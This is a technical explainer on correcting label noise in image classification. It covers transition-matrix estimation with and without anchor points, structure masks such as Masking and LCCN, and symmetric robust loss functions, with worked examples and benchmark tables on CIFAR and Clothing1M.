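With ten classes, 45% pair noise most weakens a pattern in which class probabilities alternate, slightly higher for the first class, slightly lower for the second, and so on. Each class passes 45% of its probability to a neighbour that deviates in the opposite direction, so the pattern shrinks to 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10 of its original size. Under 50% symmetric noise, every difference between class probabilities shrinks to 0.5 − 0.056 = 0.44 of its original size.

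| | Pair noise, 45% | Symmetric noise, 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest singular value of T | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| Worst magnification by the inverse | 10 | 2.25 |
| Extra data needed to compensate | about 100 times | about 5 times |
| Weight of the recorded label's loss | 2.10 | 2.125 |
| Weights of the other nine losses | −1.72, 1.41, −1.15, … −0.35 | −0.125 each |

The third row follows from the rule that sampling error falls with the square root of the number of examples. At 50% pair noise, the smallest singular value of T is zero, so T has no inverse.

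These are worst cases and may seldom arise in image classification. The difference between "certainly a cat" and "certainly a deer" doesn't follow the alternating pattern, and pair noise shrinks it to 0.51 of its size, compared with 0.44 under symmetric noise. If T is known and most pictures clearly belong to one class, 45% pair noise may even be easier to correct than symmetric noise, because each recorded label leaves only two possible classes. Finding T is the greater difficulty.

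### Reading the matrix off anchor points

Estimating T from noisy data alone seems impossible at first, because nobody knows which labels are wrong. Anchor points offer a way. An anchor point for class i is an input that belongs to class i with certainty, so its clean probabilities are 1 for that class and 0 for the others. The identity then reduces to

$$P(\tilde y = j \mid x^{i}) = T_{ij}$$

and the noisy probabilities of this one input are row i of the matrix. In the two-class case, Liu and Tao (2014), in *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting*, take the smallest noisy probability of a label as the rate at which the other class receives it. No picture is less likely to carry the label "cat" than one that certainly shows a dog, and for that picture the probability is 0.4.

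Patrini and colleagues turned this into a two-stage method. They first train an ordinary network on the noisy labels. For each class i, they then find the picture to which the network gives the highest probability of label i, and copy the network's probabilities for that picture into row i. In practice they mostly used the picture at the 97th percentile instead, to guard against a single freak prediction. In the second stage, they train again with the corrected loss.

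The method needs anchor points in the data, and a network whose probabilities match the real label frequencies. A network that has memorised its labels gives nearly every recorded label a probability close to 1, so the estimated matrix would show almost no noise. If anchor points are missing, the method overestimates the noise. In the two-class example, if the clearest cat is a cat with probability only 0.95, its noisy probability of "cat" is 0.78 instead of 0.80.

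Pair noise can also lead the program to choose the wrong anchor points. At a noise rate of 45%, true cats carry the label "cat" with probability 0.55, and birds carry it with probability 0.45. If the network's estimates are wrong by enough to reverse this order, the program can pick a bird as the anchor point for cats. If the same error occurred in every class, all rows of the matrix would shift by one, and the corrected network would systematically answer with a neighbouring class. This may explain why forward correction did worse than guessing on MNIST and CIFAR-10 under 45% pair noise in the Co-teaching experiments. In later tests by another group, the same method averaged 77.4% on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 6.9 points between runs.

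Small errors in T can matter too. *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* (Xia, Liu and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with five classes in which two slightly wrong entries change the matrix by 2% overall. The correct clean probabilities are highest for the fourth class, at 0.30, compared with 0.25 for the third. The wrong matrix gives 0.26 for the fourth class and 0.28 for the third, so the prediction changes.

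### When do the data determine T?

Without further assumptions, noisy labels don't determine the error rates. Suppose that a group of pictures carries the label "cat" 55% of the time and "deer" 45% of the time. The pictures may all clearly show cats, with 45% pair noise in the labels. Or the labels may be correct, and the pictures so blurred that 55% show cats and 45% show deer. Both explanations predict the same data, however many pictures there are. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data would leave only one possible value for it, so the noise rate here is not identifiable.

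When errors depend only on the class, T is identifiable if every class has an anchor point and each diagonal entry of T is the largest in its row. The second condition excludes solutions that only rename the classes. Masking can narrow the choice of T further by using prior knowledge of which confusions are possible.

Neither assumption is enough if errors depend on the individual image. Each image then has its own matrix T(x), and the data determine only the product of that matrix and the image's clean probabilities. For example, labellers call the dark cats described earlier "dog" 70% of the time. Those labels fit equally well whether the images are certainly cats with a 70% error rate or certainly dogs with a 30% error rate. An anchor point doesn't resolve this, because its row describes only the errors on that one image.

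A single matrix can still help as an approximation. On Clothing1M, Patrini and colleagues estimated T by comparing clean and noisy labels for the same images. Forward correction raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.8%, a much smaller gain than they got with artificial noise. Further training of this network on 50,000 clean labels raised accuracy to 80.4%.

### Estimation without anchor points

Xia and colleagues start from the anchor-point estimate and let training adjust it. Their method, T-revision, adds a table of corrections ΔT and learns it together with the classifier. The loss of each example gets the weight

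$$w(x, \tilde y) = \frac{p_{\tilde y}(x)}{\big(T^{\top} p(x)\big)_{\tilde y}}$$

which is the clean probability of the recorded label divided by its noisy probability. For the cat picture above, the weight is 0.9/0.76 = 1.18 if the label is "cat" and 0.1/0.24 = 0.42 if it is "dog". With the correct probabilities, these weights turn the average noisy loss into the clean loss, as backward correction does, but they need no inverse and are never negative.

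To test the method without anchor points, Xia and colleagues removed the clearest 20% of the images in each class before adding noise. With 50% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, this lowered the accuracy of the weighted loss from 80.2% to 77.7%, and revising the matrix T raised it to 81.6%. With no images removed, revising T raised accuracy from 80.2% to 83.4%. Their theorem limits the gap between the weighted loss on the training set and on new data, but it doesn't show that the revised matrix approaches the true one.

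Li, Liu and colleagues (2021) do prove this, with a geometric argument, in *Provably End-to-end Label-Noise Learning without Anchor Points*. By the identity, every picture's noisy probabilities are a weighted average of the rows of T. With three classes, the rows are the corners of a triangle, and all pictures lie inside it. Anchor points sit on the corners. Without anchor points, infinitely many triangles enclose the pictures, but the true triangle is the smallest if the pictures spread out far enough.

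The method, VolMinNet, trains the network and an estimated matrix T̂ together on

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} -\log\big(\hat T^{\top} p(x_k)\big)_{\tilde y_k} \;+\; \lambda \log\det \hat T$$

The first term is the forward-corrected loss, and the second shrinks the volume that the rows of T̂ enclose. By construction, each diagonal entry of T̂ is the largest in its row.

Li and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the exact version of this problem recovers both T and the clean probabilities if those probabilities are "sufficiently scattered". With three classes, the region spanned by the pictures' clean probabilities must contain the largest circle that fits inside the triangle of all possible probabilities. A further condition rules out rotated triangles. No picture's class has to be certain. It is enough if, for each pair of classes, some pictures are 70% one class and 30% the other,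 and some are the reverse. With two classes, the condition still requires anchor points.

The table gives test accuracy in per cent from the experiments of Li and colleagues, averaged over five runs on the same networks.

| | CIFAR-10, pair 45% | CIFAR-10, symmetric 50% | CIFAR-100, pair 45% | CIFAR-100, symmetric 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-teaching | 73.0 | 75.6 | 28.0 | 36.8 |
| Forward correction | 77.4 | 74.8 | 36.9 | 41.9 |
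| T-revision | 78.9 | 80.0 | 41.6 | 49.1 |
| VolMinNet | 88.5 | 83.4 | 58.9 | 53.9 |

VolMinNet gains most under pair noise, where it also scores higher than under symmetric noise. This supports the view that pair noise is hard mainly because T is hard to estimate. On CIFAR-100 with 45% pair noise, VolMinNet's estimate of T had a relative error of about 0.25, compared with about 0.75 for the other estimators. It is not fully clear why VolMinNet works so well, because the theorem assumes unlimited data and an exact fit, while the experiments use 45,000 training images and a small penalty. Li and colleagues think the remaining bottleneck is estimating the noisy probabilities.

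### An estimator with an error bound

Consistency proofs such as this one don't bound the error in the estimated matrix for a given amount of data. De Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues give such a bound in *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (September 2026). To their knowledge, it is the first for this problem.

The method replaces the single anchor point with a group of pictures. For each class j, a selection rule accepts the pictures most likely to carry label j, but it must accept at least a share γ of all pictures. The program then counts the recorded labels in the accepted group. If 55% of the pictures accepted for "cat" carry the label "cat" and 45% carry "deer", those shares become the cat row of T̂. Counting labels in a group avoids estimating the exact label probabilities of any one picture, which in the worst case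 gets much harder as inputs gain dimensions. For probabilities that vary smoothly over ten dimensions, halving the error can take about 4,000 times as much data, whereas halving the error of a count takes four times as much.

The analysis assumes that errors depend only on the class and that correct examples of a class are more likely to carry its label than examples of any other class are. It also relaxes the anchor-point assumption: for each class, there must be a group of the required size that contains few pictures of other classes. The smallest possible share of such intruders is R. If the selection rule does worse than the best rule by ε, and m accepted pictures are available for counting, then with probability at least 1 − δ every entry in row j satisfies

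$$|\hat T_{ji} - T_{ji}| \;\le\; C_T\,(R + \varepsilon) + \sqrt{\frac{2\log(K/\delta)}{m}}, \qquad C_T = \frac{2}{T_{jj} - \max_{l \ne j} T_{lj}}$$

where K is the number of classes. The rule must come from other pictures than those counted. If no group is free of intruders, part of the error remains however much data there is.

The constant C_T is 20 for 45% pair noise and 4.5 for 50% symmetric noise. If R + ε is 0.01, the first term is 0.20 under pair noise and 0.045 under symmetric noise. With ten classes, 250 counted pictures and 95% confidence, the second term adds 0.21. The bound therefore allows an error of 0.41 under pair noise, which is far too large to tell 0.55 from 0.45, so it has little practical use in the harder worked example.

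De Juan and colleagues propose two algorithms. The first scores each picture and accepts those above a threshold. The second trains classifiers with different penalties for rejecting a picture and keeps the one whose accepted pictures have the highest share of label j. The bound for the threshold algorithm is so loose that it exceeds 1 unless roughly 19,000 pictures per class pass, which is more than CIFAR-10 has in each class.

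The measured errors were much smaller than these bounds. The table shows the mean absolute error per entry of T under 45% "flip" noise, which resembles pair noise except at the ends of the list of classes. Letter is a tabular dataset of measurements of printed letters in 26 classes, and Satellite is a similar dataset with six classes.

| | Anchor points | Threshold | Rejection cost |
|---|---|---|---|
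| CIFAR-10 | 0.029 | 0.036 | 0.015 |
| MNIST, neural network | 0.016 | 0.033 | 0.008 |
| Letter, random forest | 0.046 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| Satellite, random forest | 0.039 | 0.044 | 0.045 |

De Juan and colleagues tested seven combinations of dataset and classifier with this noise. The anchor-point method beat the threshold algorithm in four of them and both new algorithms in two. Under 20% symmetric noise, the new algorithms were usually better, but the differences on CIFAR-10 were small (0.009 for the anchor-point method, 0.008 and 0.006 for the new algorithms).

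The CIFAR-10 tests used features from a large pretrained vision model, so they don't show how the estimator performs when a network has to learn its features from the noisy labels. De Juan and colleagues measured only the error of T. They did not train a corrected classifier or compare the estimator with VolMinNet. They say the estimator is weaker when there are many classes or when some classes are rare, because each class needs its own selection rule and enough examples to count.

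### What does consistency promise?

Xia and colleagues distinguish two guarantees. A method is risk-consistent if its corrected loss on noisy data approaches the clean loss as the amount of data grows. It is classifier-consistent if the classifier it learns approaches the best one for clean data. Backward correction is both, and forward correction is classifier-consistent. Both guarantees require the true T, a network flexible enough to represent the right probabilities, and training that finds the minimum of the loss.

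A consistent method can still perform badly on a dataset of realistic size. Under 50% symmetric noise, each noisy probability is 0.056 plus 0.444 times the clean probability, so the most probable class stays the same. Uncorrected cross-entropy is therefore classifier-consistent too, as Patrini and colleagues point out. Yet standard training did badly under this noise in the Co-teaching experiments, because the training set was limited and the network memorised its labels.

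The guarantee no longer holds if the matrix is wrong. Suppose a developer in the two-class example knows that 30% of all labels are wrong and assumes the rate is the same for cats and dogs. The blurred picture, whose noisy probability of "cat" is 0.56, then gets a corrected probability of (0.56 − 0.3)/0.4 = 0.65, when the right value is 0.4. The corrected classifier makes exactly the same mistakes as the uncorrected one, and more data would not help.

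Even a correct matrix does not prevent memorisation. Under 50% symmetric noise, a network that classifies clear pictures perfectly has an average forward-corrected loss of 1.79, but one that memorises the recorded labels has a loss of 0.69. Under 45% pair noise, memorisation lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.60. A flexible network can therefore reduce its corrected loss on a finite training set by fitting the errors. *Label Noise* (2023) identifies this overfitting in forward-corrected losses and proposes a lower bound on the training loss, based on the smallest average loss that any classifier can achieve on new data with the same noise.

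## What does Masking add to the estimation of labelling errors?

Estimators of the transition matrix T usually use no prior knowledge of which classes labellers confuse, although people often have some. For example, a labeller may take a cat for a dog, but hardly ever for a car. *Masking* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) uses such knowledge to rule out some cells of T in advance, so that the program only has to estimate the others. Despite its name, the method hides no part of the input, unlike masked autoencoders, which learn features by filling in missing pieces of an image.

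Each row of T adds up to 1, so a matrix for ten classes has 10 × 9 = 90 free entries. Suppose the classes form a sequence and labellers confuse only neighbouring classes. The two classes at the ends then have one possible wrong label each and the other eight have two, which leaves 18 free entries. With 100 classes in 20 groups of five, and confusions only within a group, the number falls from 9,900 to 400. The 500 training images of each CIFAR-100 class are then used to estimate four error rates instead of 99.

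A mask can also settle part of the earlier puzzle about pictures labelled "cat" 55% of the time and "deer" 45%. If each picture clearly shows one animal and a correct mask allows errors only from each class to the next, the pictures must show cats, because cats can be labelled "deer" but deer are never labelled "cat". The same reasoning works if 60% of the labels are "deer", so a correct mask is one of the extra assumptions that can make pair noise above 50% solvable. If the mask allowed confusion in both directions, the pictures could show either animal. With either mask, the labels could still be right and the pictures blurred.

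### Three structures

Han and colleagues describe three patterns of confusion that people could recognise without knowing any error rates.

| Structure | Example | Possible errors | Free entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column-diagonal | scenery photos with a dog or cat in the foreground | any class to "dog" or "cat" | 18 of 90 (ten classes) |
| Tri-diagonal | a series of similar terrier breeds | each class to its neighbours | 18 of 90 (ten classes) |
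| Block-diagonal | aquatic mammals and flowers | beaver to dolphin, but never to a flower | 400 of 9,900 (100 classes) |

Symmetric noise has no such structure. Every wrong label is possible, so a correct mask leaves all 90 entries open and saves nothing.

### Learning T together with the classifier

Masking builds on a method called S-adaptation. Goldberger and Ben-Reuven (2017), in *Training Deep Neural-Networks Using a Noise Adaptation Layer*, added a second softmax layer after the network's output to turn the clean class probabilities into noisy ones. This layer serves as T and is trained with the rest of the network, so S-adaptation is in effect forward correction with an adjustable matrix. They also extended the layer to errors that depend on the input's features.

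Han and colleagues object that, with a finite dataset, this joint search has many poor solutions in which it can get stuck. One reason, according to *Safeguarded Dynamic Label Regression for Generalized Noisy Supervision* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), is that the layer's parameters follow the gradient of each small batch, so a few very noisy examples can shift the whole matrix. On CIFAR-10, the change in T after a single batch reached 16 for S-adaptation but stayed below about 0.02 for Yao and colleagues' own method. S-adaptation's test accuracy also dropped sharply during that run.

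Han and colleagues rejected the simple remedy of adding a penalty to the loss whenever T departs from the mask, because a developer would have to choose a distance measure and a weight for the penalty. Finding a good weight takes repeated training, and they estimate that one run on WebVision lasts about a week.

### How Masking enforces the structure

Masking treats the transition matrix as a random quantity, written s, and derives its structure s₀ from it with a fixed function f. Training raises a lower bound on the log probability of the recorded label:

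$$\ln P(\tilde y \mid x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{Q(s)}\left[\ln \sum_y P(\tilde y \mid y, s)\,P(y \mid x) \;-\; \ln\frac{Q(s_0)}{P(s_0)}\right], \qquad s_0 = f(s)$$

Q(s) is the model's current distribution over possible matrices, and the expectation averages over it. The first term measures how well the classifier and the matrix together predict the recorded labels, which is also the aim of S-adaptation. The second term compares the structures the model produces, Q(s₀), with the prior P(s₀), which encodes the structure a person supplied.

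The function f turns each probability into a number close to 0 for "does not occur" or close to 1 for "occurs":

$$f(s) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\big(-(s-\alpha)/\beta\big)}$$

Han and colleagues set α to 0.05 and β to 0.005. The function then maps a probability of 0.005 to about 0.0001, 0.05 to exactly 0.5, and 0.2 to almost 1. It is nearly flat away from 0.05, so error rates of 20% and 45% count as the same structure, and the choice between them depends only on the data.

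This threshold doesn't work for every number of classes. Under 50% symmetric noise, each wrong label has a probability of 0.056 with ten classes, which maps to 0.75. With 100 classes the probability is only 0.005, so every confusion would count as absent even though half the labels are wrong.

In practice the prior allows only one or a few structures, and calculating the second term directly would be numerically unstable. Han and colleagues therefore borrowed from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces samples and another learns to tell them from real ones. Their version has three parts:

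1. The generator turns random numbers into a candidate matrix s.
2. The discriminator compares f(s) with the structure that the person supplied. This replaces the second term.
3. The reconstructor combines s with the classifier's probabilities to predict the recorded label. This supplies the first term.

The comparison pushes blocked cells towards zero and open cells, where the supplied structure has a 1, above roughly 0.05. The pressure on open cells discourages a trivial solution that any mask would otherwise allow, in which T contains no errors and the classifier learns the noisy labels. It also means that opening a cell amounts to claiming that the confusion occurs. Han and colleagues note that a developer with no knowledge can open every cell, which reduces Masking to S-adaptation. For this to hold, the second term would have to ignore open cells, since 100 numbers that add up to 1 cannot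 all exceed 0.05.

### Results with a known and an estimated structure

Han and colleagues added column-diagonal and tri-diagonal noise to CIFAR-10 and block-diagonal noise to CIFAR-100, and gave Masking the true structure each time. Masking was more accurate than standard training, forward correction and S-adaptation in all three cases. With tri-diagonal and block-diagonal noise, its accuracy was close to that of a network trained on clean labels. On the tri-diagonal matrix, forward correction began with a poor estimate and S-adaptation made it worse, while Masking's estimate was much closer to the true matrix.

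These tests show the value of a correct structure. Nobody knows the true structure for Clothing1M, so Han and colleagues applied thresholds to an existing estimate of T, treating confusions with a probability above 0.1 as possible and those below 0.01 as impossible.

| Clothing1M | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard training | 68.9% |
| Forward correction | 69.8% |
| S-adaptation | 70.3% |
| Masking | 71.1% |
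| Training on clean labels | 75.2% |

Masking closed about a third of the gap between standard training and training on clean labels, but S-adaptation had already closed more than a fifth without a mask. The structure therefore added only 0.8 points. Han and colleagues suspect that their structure was wrong in places and that the true one is too complex to estimate easily. They suggest asking an expert to specify it, which should cost much less than having the expert relabel the images. The experiment doesn't test this, because its structure came from an estimated matrix, not from knowledge of clothes.

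Masking had mixed results in a later comparison, even when the structure was known. In *Conveyance*, Taha, Montavon and Körber (2026) ran it three times per setting. On CIFAR-10 with 60% column noise, which concentrates the wrong labels in "cat" and "dog", Masking scored 75.4%, against 54.7% for standard training. Under 45% asymmetric noise, which involves only four confusions, it scored 83.5% against 80.5%, a gain no larger than the spread between runs. Masking also took about 19 times as much computation as standard training.

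### What happens when the mask blocks a real confusion?

Han and colleagues left this question to future work, but the forward-corrected loss partly answers it. Suppose a developer uses a tri-diagonal mask for the 45% pair noise of the worked example. The mask allows nine of the ten real confusions but blocks the tenth, which wraps around from "truck", the last class in CIFAR-10, to "aeroplane", the first.

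Of the truck pictures, 55% are labelled "truck" and 45% "aeroplane". If the blocked cell is exactly zero, a network that assigns a truck picture a probability of 1 for "truck" has an infinite loss whenever the label is "aeroplane". With the rest of the matrix correct, the loss is lowest when the network gives these pictures a probability of 0.55 for "truck" and 0.45 for "aeroplane". An uncorrected network would learn the same values, so the correction doesn't help with trucks, though it still helps with the other nine classes. The network still predicts "truck", but by a small margin. If 60% of trucks were labelled "aeroplane", it would predict "aeroplane", an error that a correct mask could have prevented.

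Masking enforces the block less strictly. A real confusion of 3% maps to only 0.02, so it can remain in a blocked cell with almost no penalty, whereas one of 45% clearly violates the structure. The data also provide evidence against the mistaken block, since the average loss on truck pictures is 0.96 with the cell blocked and 0.69 with the true matrix. Whether this evidence would change the model's estimate depends on the balance between the discriminator and the reconstructor. In the formula itself, no amount of data could outweigh a prior that gives every other structure a probability of zero.

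Taha and colleagues measured the effect of wrong masks, though for their own method. It uses the mask without estimating T. For a recorded label t, let S be the set of classes that could carry this label, and let p_S be the total probability that the network gives to them. The loss is

$$\ell = \log\left(1 + a\,\frac{1-p_t}{p_t} + b\,\frac{1-p_S}{p_S}\right)$$

with a = 0.1 and b = 10 in the noise experiments. For a bird labelled "cat" under pair noise, S contains "bird" and "cat". If the network gives "bird" a probability of 0.9 and "cat" and "truck" 0.05 each, the loss is 1.23. If it gives "truck" 0.9 and the other two 0.05 each, the loss is 4.53. Cross-entropy would be 3.00 both times. The network can therefore disagree with a label cheaply, provided that it stays within the set.

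Taha and colleagues kept the noisy CIFAR-10 labels fixed and changed only the mask. They either opened cells for label confusions that never occurred or blocked cells for confusions that did. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Mask | Column noise, 60% | Asymmetric noise, 45% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80.0 | 89.7 |
| False cells added, half as many as the true ones | 66.3 | 88.6 |
| False cells added, as many as the true ones | 57.9 | 87.6 |
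| Half of the true cells blocked | 55.4 | 84.5 |
| All true cells blocked | 54.8 | 80.4 |
| Standard training | 54.7 | 80.5 |

Blocking real confusions returns accuracy to the level of standard training, as in the truck example. Even a small mistake matters under column noise, where blocking a tenth of the cells, about two of 18, lowered accuracy by six points, while opening as many false ones lowered it by two. Taha and colleagues conclude that a developer should leave a cell open when in doubt. This advice may suit Masking less well, because Masking pushes every open cell above 5%.

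Opening too many cells also hurts performance in other tasks. When Taha and colleagues used their loss to estimate people's ages from photographs, the error was smallest when the set covered ages within two years of the label, and grew as they widened the set.

Ordered classes such as ages or stages of a disease seem made for a tri-diagonal mask, but errors may reach further than the next class. *Ordinal Adaptive Correction* (2025) simulates them with a bell curve, in which the probability of a wrong label falls with its distance from the correct one:

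$$T_{ij} \propto \exp\left(-\frac{(i-j)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad i \ne j$$

In its experiments σ is 3, so only about a third of the errors for the fifth of ten classes go to the two neighbouring classes. A tri-diagonal mask would block the rest. The curve is assumed rather than measured from labellers, but it describes a plausible case in which the obvious mask is badly wrong.

### Softening or replacing the mask

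Jiangchao Yao, who shared the first authorship of *Masking*, soon worked on a method without a fixed structure. Yao and colleagues say that methods like Masking improve accuracy but need careful tuning. Their alternative, LCCN, keeps a table that counts how often each class seems to have received each label. After some ordinary training, it repeats three steps for every batch:

1. For each image, the program multiplies the network's probability for each class by the estimated probability that this class gets the recorded label.
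2. It draws a class at random in proportion to these products and trains the network on that class.
3. It updates the counts, and with them its estimate of T.

The prior, a Dirichlet distribution, adds a small positive number to every cell, so every confusion remains possible. Suppose a picture is labelled "aeroplane", and the network gives "truck" a probability of 0.9 and "aeroplane" 0.1. Suppose also that an estimated 2% of trucks and 60% of aeroplanes carry this label. Multiplying each probability by the matching rate gives 0.018 for "truck" and 0.06 for "aeroplane", so the program draws "truck" 23% of the time. Each such draw raises the estimated share of trucks labelled "aeroplane", so the method can pick up a confusion that a strict mask would have blocked.

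The counts also keep T stable. Yao and colleagues prove a limit on how much one batch can change a row of T. With 128 images in a batch and 5,000 in a class, the changes in the row's entries add up to at most about 0.05.

On CIFAR-100, with 40% of labels changed to another class in the same group, LCCN scored 65.5%, compared with 52.7% for S-adaptation and 51.7% for standard training. At 50%, LCCN scored 33.7% and standard training scored 33.4%. At that rate, the correct label and one wrong label are equally common, and a soft prior offers no way to tell them apart.

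On Clothing1M, LCCN reached 71.6% accuracy, half a percentage point more than Masking, and the baselines were almost identical in the two sets of experiments. When Yao and colleagues started LCCN from a transition matrix based on manual annotation, accuracy rose to 73.1%. Knowledge about labelling errors was therefore useful on this dataset, and it helped more as a starting point that training could revise.

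Other replacements use general assumptions instead of facts about particular classes. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) chooses among the combinations of classifier and matrix that fit the same noisy labels. Label noise makes the probabilities of different pictures more alike, so the method selects the combination whose clean predictions differ most from picture to picture, measured by total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences between two lists of probabilities). In the cat-and-deer puzzle, it selects the explanation that the pictures are clear and the labels wrong, rather than that the pictures are blurred and the labels correct. This assumption is reasonable for most photographs but wrong where the classes really overlap.

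CANOLA, the method in *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026), first trains a model on examples that it classifies as clean. It then estimates T using that model's class probabilities in place of the missing correct labels. Using probabilities instead of a single predicted label for each example reduces the effect of individual mistakes, but if the selected examples share a labelling error, the model can reproduce that error in T.

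No mask can prevent the memorisation that occurs even with the true matrix. According to *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (2026), forward correction with the correct matrix for each image still reaches its best accuracy early and later falls back to the level of uncorrected training. *Noisy Ostracods* (2024) reports a similar problem with real errors in an image dataset of ostracods, which are tiny crustaceans. The dataset's creators checked the labels by hand and gave a correction method the resulting true matrix, but it still performed poorly. They suspect that the errors depend on more than the class.

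## Can the loss function itself resist wrong labels?

Loss correction depends on an accurate estimate of the transition matrix T. Some loss functions need no estimate because, under certain kinds of noise, the same classifier minimises them whether the labels are noisy or clean. A developer can replace cross-entropy with one of these functions and leave the rest of the training program unchanged.

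### The symmetry condition

Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, gave a condition under which this works. They call a loss symmetric if, for any prediction, its values for the K possible labels add up to the same constant C:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \ell(f(x), k) = C$$

Under symmetric noise at rate η, a label is correct with probability 1 − η, and each wrong label has probability η/(K − 1). For a picture of class y, the average loss over the noisy labels is therefore

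$$(1-\eta)\,\ell(f(x),y) + \frac{\eta}{K-1}\sum_{k \ne y} \ell(f(x),k)$$

By the condition, the sum over the wrong labels equals C − ℓ(f(x), y). Substituting this and averaging over all pictures gives

$$R_{\text{noisy}}(f) = \left(1 - \frac{\eta K}{K-1}\right) R_{\text{clean}}(f) + \frac{\eta\, C}{K-1}$$

where the risk R is the average loss over unlimited data. The last term is the same for every classifier. As long as the factor in brackets is positive, which means η < (K − 1)/K, the classifier with the lowest clean risk also has the lowest noisy risk. For ten classes and 50% noise the factor is 1 − 5/9 = 0.44, and it reaches zero at 90% noise. The proof doesn't require anyone to know η, and it holds for blurred pictures as well as clear ones.

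Mean absolute error meets the condition. It adds up the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities and the label, written as 1 for the recorded class and 0 for the others. If the recorded class has probability p, the loss is 2 − 2p. Summed over ten possible labels, the loss is always 18. Cross-entropy fails the condition because its sum depends on the prediction. The sum is 23.0 if every class has a probability of 0.1, but 41.5 if one class has 0.91 and the others 0.01 each. Noisy labels therefore penalise confident predictions under cross-entropy.

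With 60% symmetric noise on MNIST, Ghosh and colleagues measured 98.0% test accuracy for mean absolute error and 58.9% for cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10, the scores were 53.3% and 30.8%. Mean absolute error scored 78.1% on CIFAR-10 without noise, so it lost 25 points even though the theorem covers this kind of noise. Squared error did about as well on noisy CIFAR-10 (52.6%), although it doesn't meet the theorem's condition because its sum over the ten labels varies between 9 and 18.

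### Why does mean absolute error train slowly?

*A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions* (Ou and Zhang, 2023) compares losses by the weight they give each example. It defines an example's margin as log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the network assigns to the recorded label. The margin is positive when that label is more likely than all the others combined. Many losses change the network's scores in the same direction, which increases the margin, and differ only in how they weight each example. The weight is 1 − p for cross-entropy and proportional to p(1 − p) for mean absolute error.

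The extra factor p protects against wrong labels because a network that has learned what cats look like gives the label "dog" a small p on a cat picture. But an untrained network gives every label a small p. With 100 classes, p is about 0.01, so the weight is 0.99 under cross-entropy and 0.01 under mean absolute error. Training with mean absolute error can therefore end before the network has learned much.

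This happens even with clean labels. On CIFAR-100, Ou and Zhang measured 71.0% test accuracy for cross-entropy and 9.9% for mean absolute error, which reached only 10.3% on the training set. On CIFAR-10, where p starts at about 0.1, the two losses scored within about a point of each other. In *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, Zhang and Sabuncu (2018) had reported the same problem with a different training setup. Their network peaked at 38.3% on clean CIFAR-100 during 2,000 epochs with mean absolute error, and passed that score within seven epochs with cross-entropy.

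### Generalised cross-entropy and other compromises

Zhang and Sabuncu proposed a loss between the two:

$$\ell_q = \frac{1 - p^q}{q}, \qquad 0 < q \le 1$$

At q = 1 this loss is mean absolute error up to a constant factor, and as q approaches 0 it becomes cross-entropy. Its weight on the margin is p^q(1 − p). The table compares the weights for q = 0.7, with mean absolute error written as 1 − p.

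| Probability of the recorded label | Cross-entropy | Generalised, q = 0.7 | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (confident) | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 (doubtful) | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 (very doubtful) | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

Cross-entropy gives the doubtful example nine times as much weight as the confident one. The generalised loss gives it about twice as much, so a wrong label can't dominate the update as easily, but a correct label on a difficult picture still has some influence.

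The tradeoff is a weaker guarantee. For ten classes and q = 0.7, the sum of the losses over all labels varies between 11.4 and 12.9 instead of staying constant. With 50% symmetric noise, Zhang and Sabuncu's bound implies that the classifier with the lowest noisy risk can have a clean risk up to 0.18 above the best possible. That is roughly the loss on an image when the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.83.

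A truncated version of the loss is constant when p is below 0.5. Examples in that range contribute no gradient, so the loss drops them much as Co-teaching's filter does. Since nearly all examples fall below 0.5 at the start, training alternates between choosing which examples to keep and updating the network.

Ou and Zhang instead changed the weights of mean absolute error to suit the number of classes, by dividing the margin by a constant. With 100 classes, for example, dividing by 2.5 raises the starting weight from 0.01 to 0.12. On CIFAR-100, their rescaled loss reached 71.0% accuracy with clean labels and 60.6% with 40% symmetric noise, compared with 1.3% for the original loss at that noise level. With more than two classes, the rescaled loss no longer has a constant sum over labels, so it gained this accuracy by giving up the exact symmetry condition.

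It is possible to keep the condition. Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, prove that any loss splits into a symmetric part and a part that doesn't depend on the label. Subtracting a loss's average over all labels leaves the symmetric part. For cross-entropy this is the "unhinged" loss

$$-z_y + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} z_k$$

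where z are the class scores before softmax. Its gradient never shrinks, however well the network fits an example, and the loss has no lower limit. Lemire Paquin and colleagues show that it is essentially the only convex symmetric loss that treats all classes alike and never increases with the recorded label's score. They therefore combine it with mean absolute error, which limits the effect of badly fitted examples, and report competitive results on standard benchmarks.

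When all class scores are equal, ordinary cross-entropy has the same gradient as the unhinged loss. Scores are nearly equal at the start of training, so the first steps with cross-entropy are close to those with a symmetric loss. This fits the finding that networks learn mostly from correct labels early in training.

### Pair noise and unclear pictures

The proof above uses the fact that symmetric noise spreads errors evenly. Under pair noise the wrong labels don't add up to C − ℓ, because only one of them occurs. Ghosh and colleagues prove a separate theorem for noise that depends on the class, with three conditions:

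- The loss is symmetric and never exceeds C/(K − 1), which holds for mean absolute error.
- Each class keeps its correct label more often than it receives any particular wrong one. At 45% pair noise this holds, by 0.55 to 0.45.
- The best classifier has a clean risk of exactly zero.

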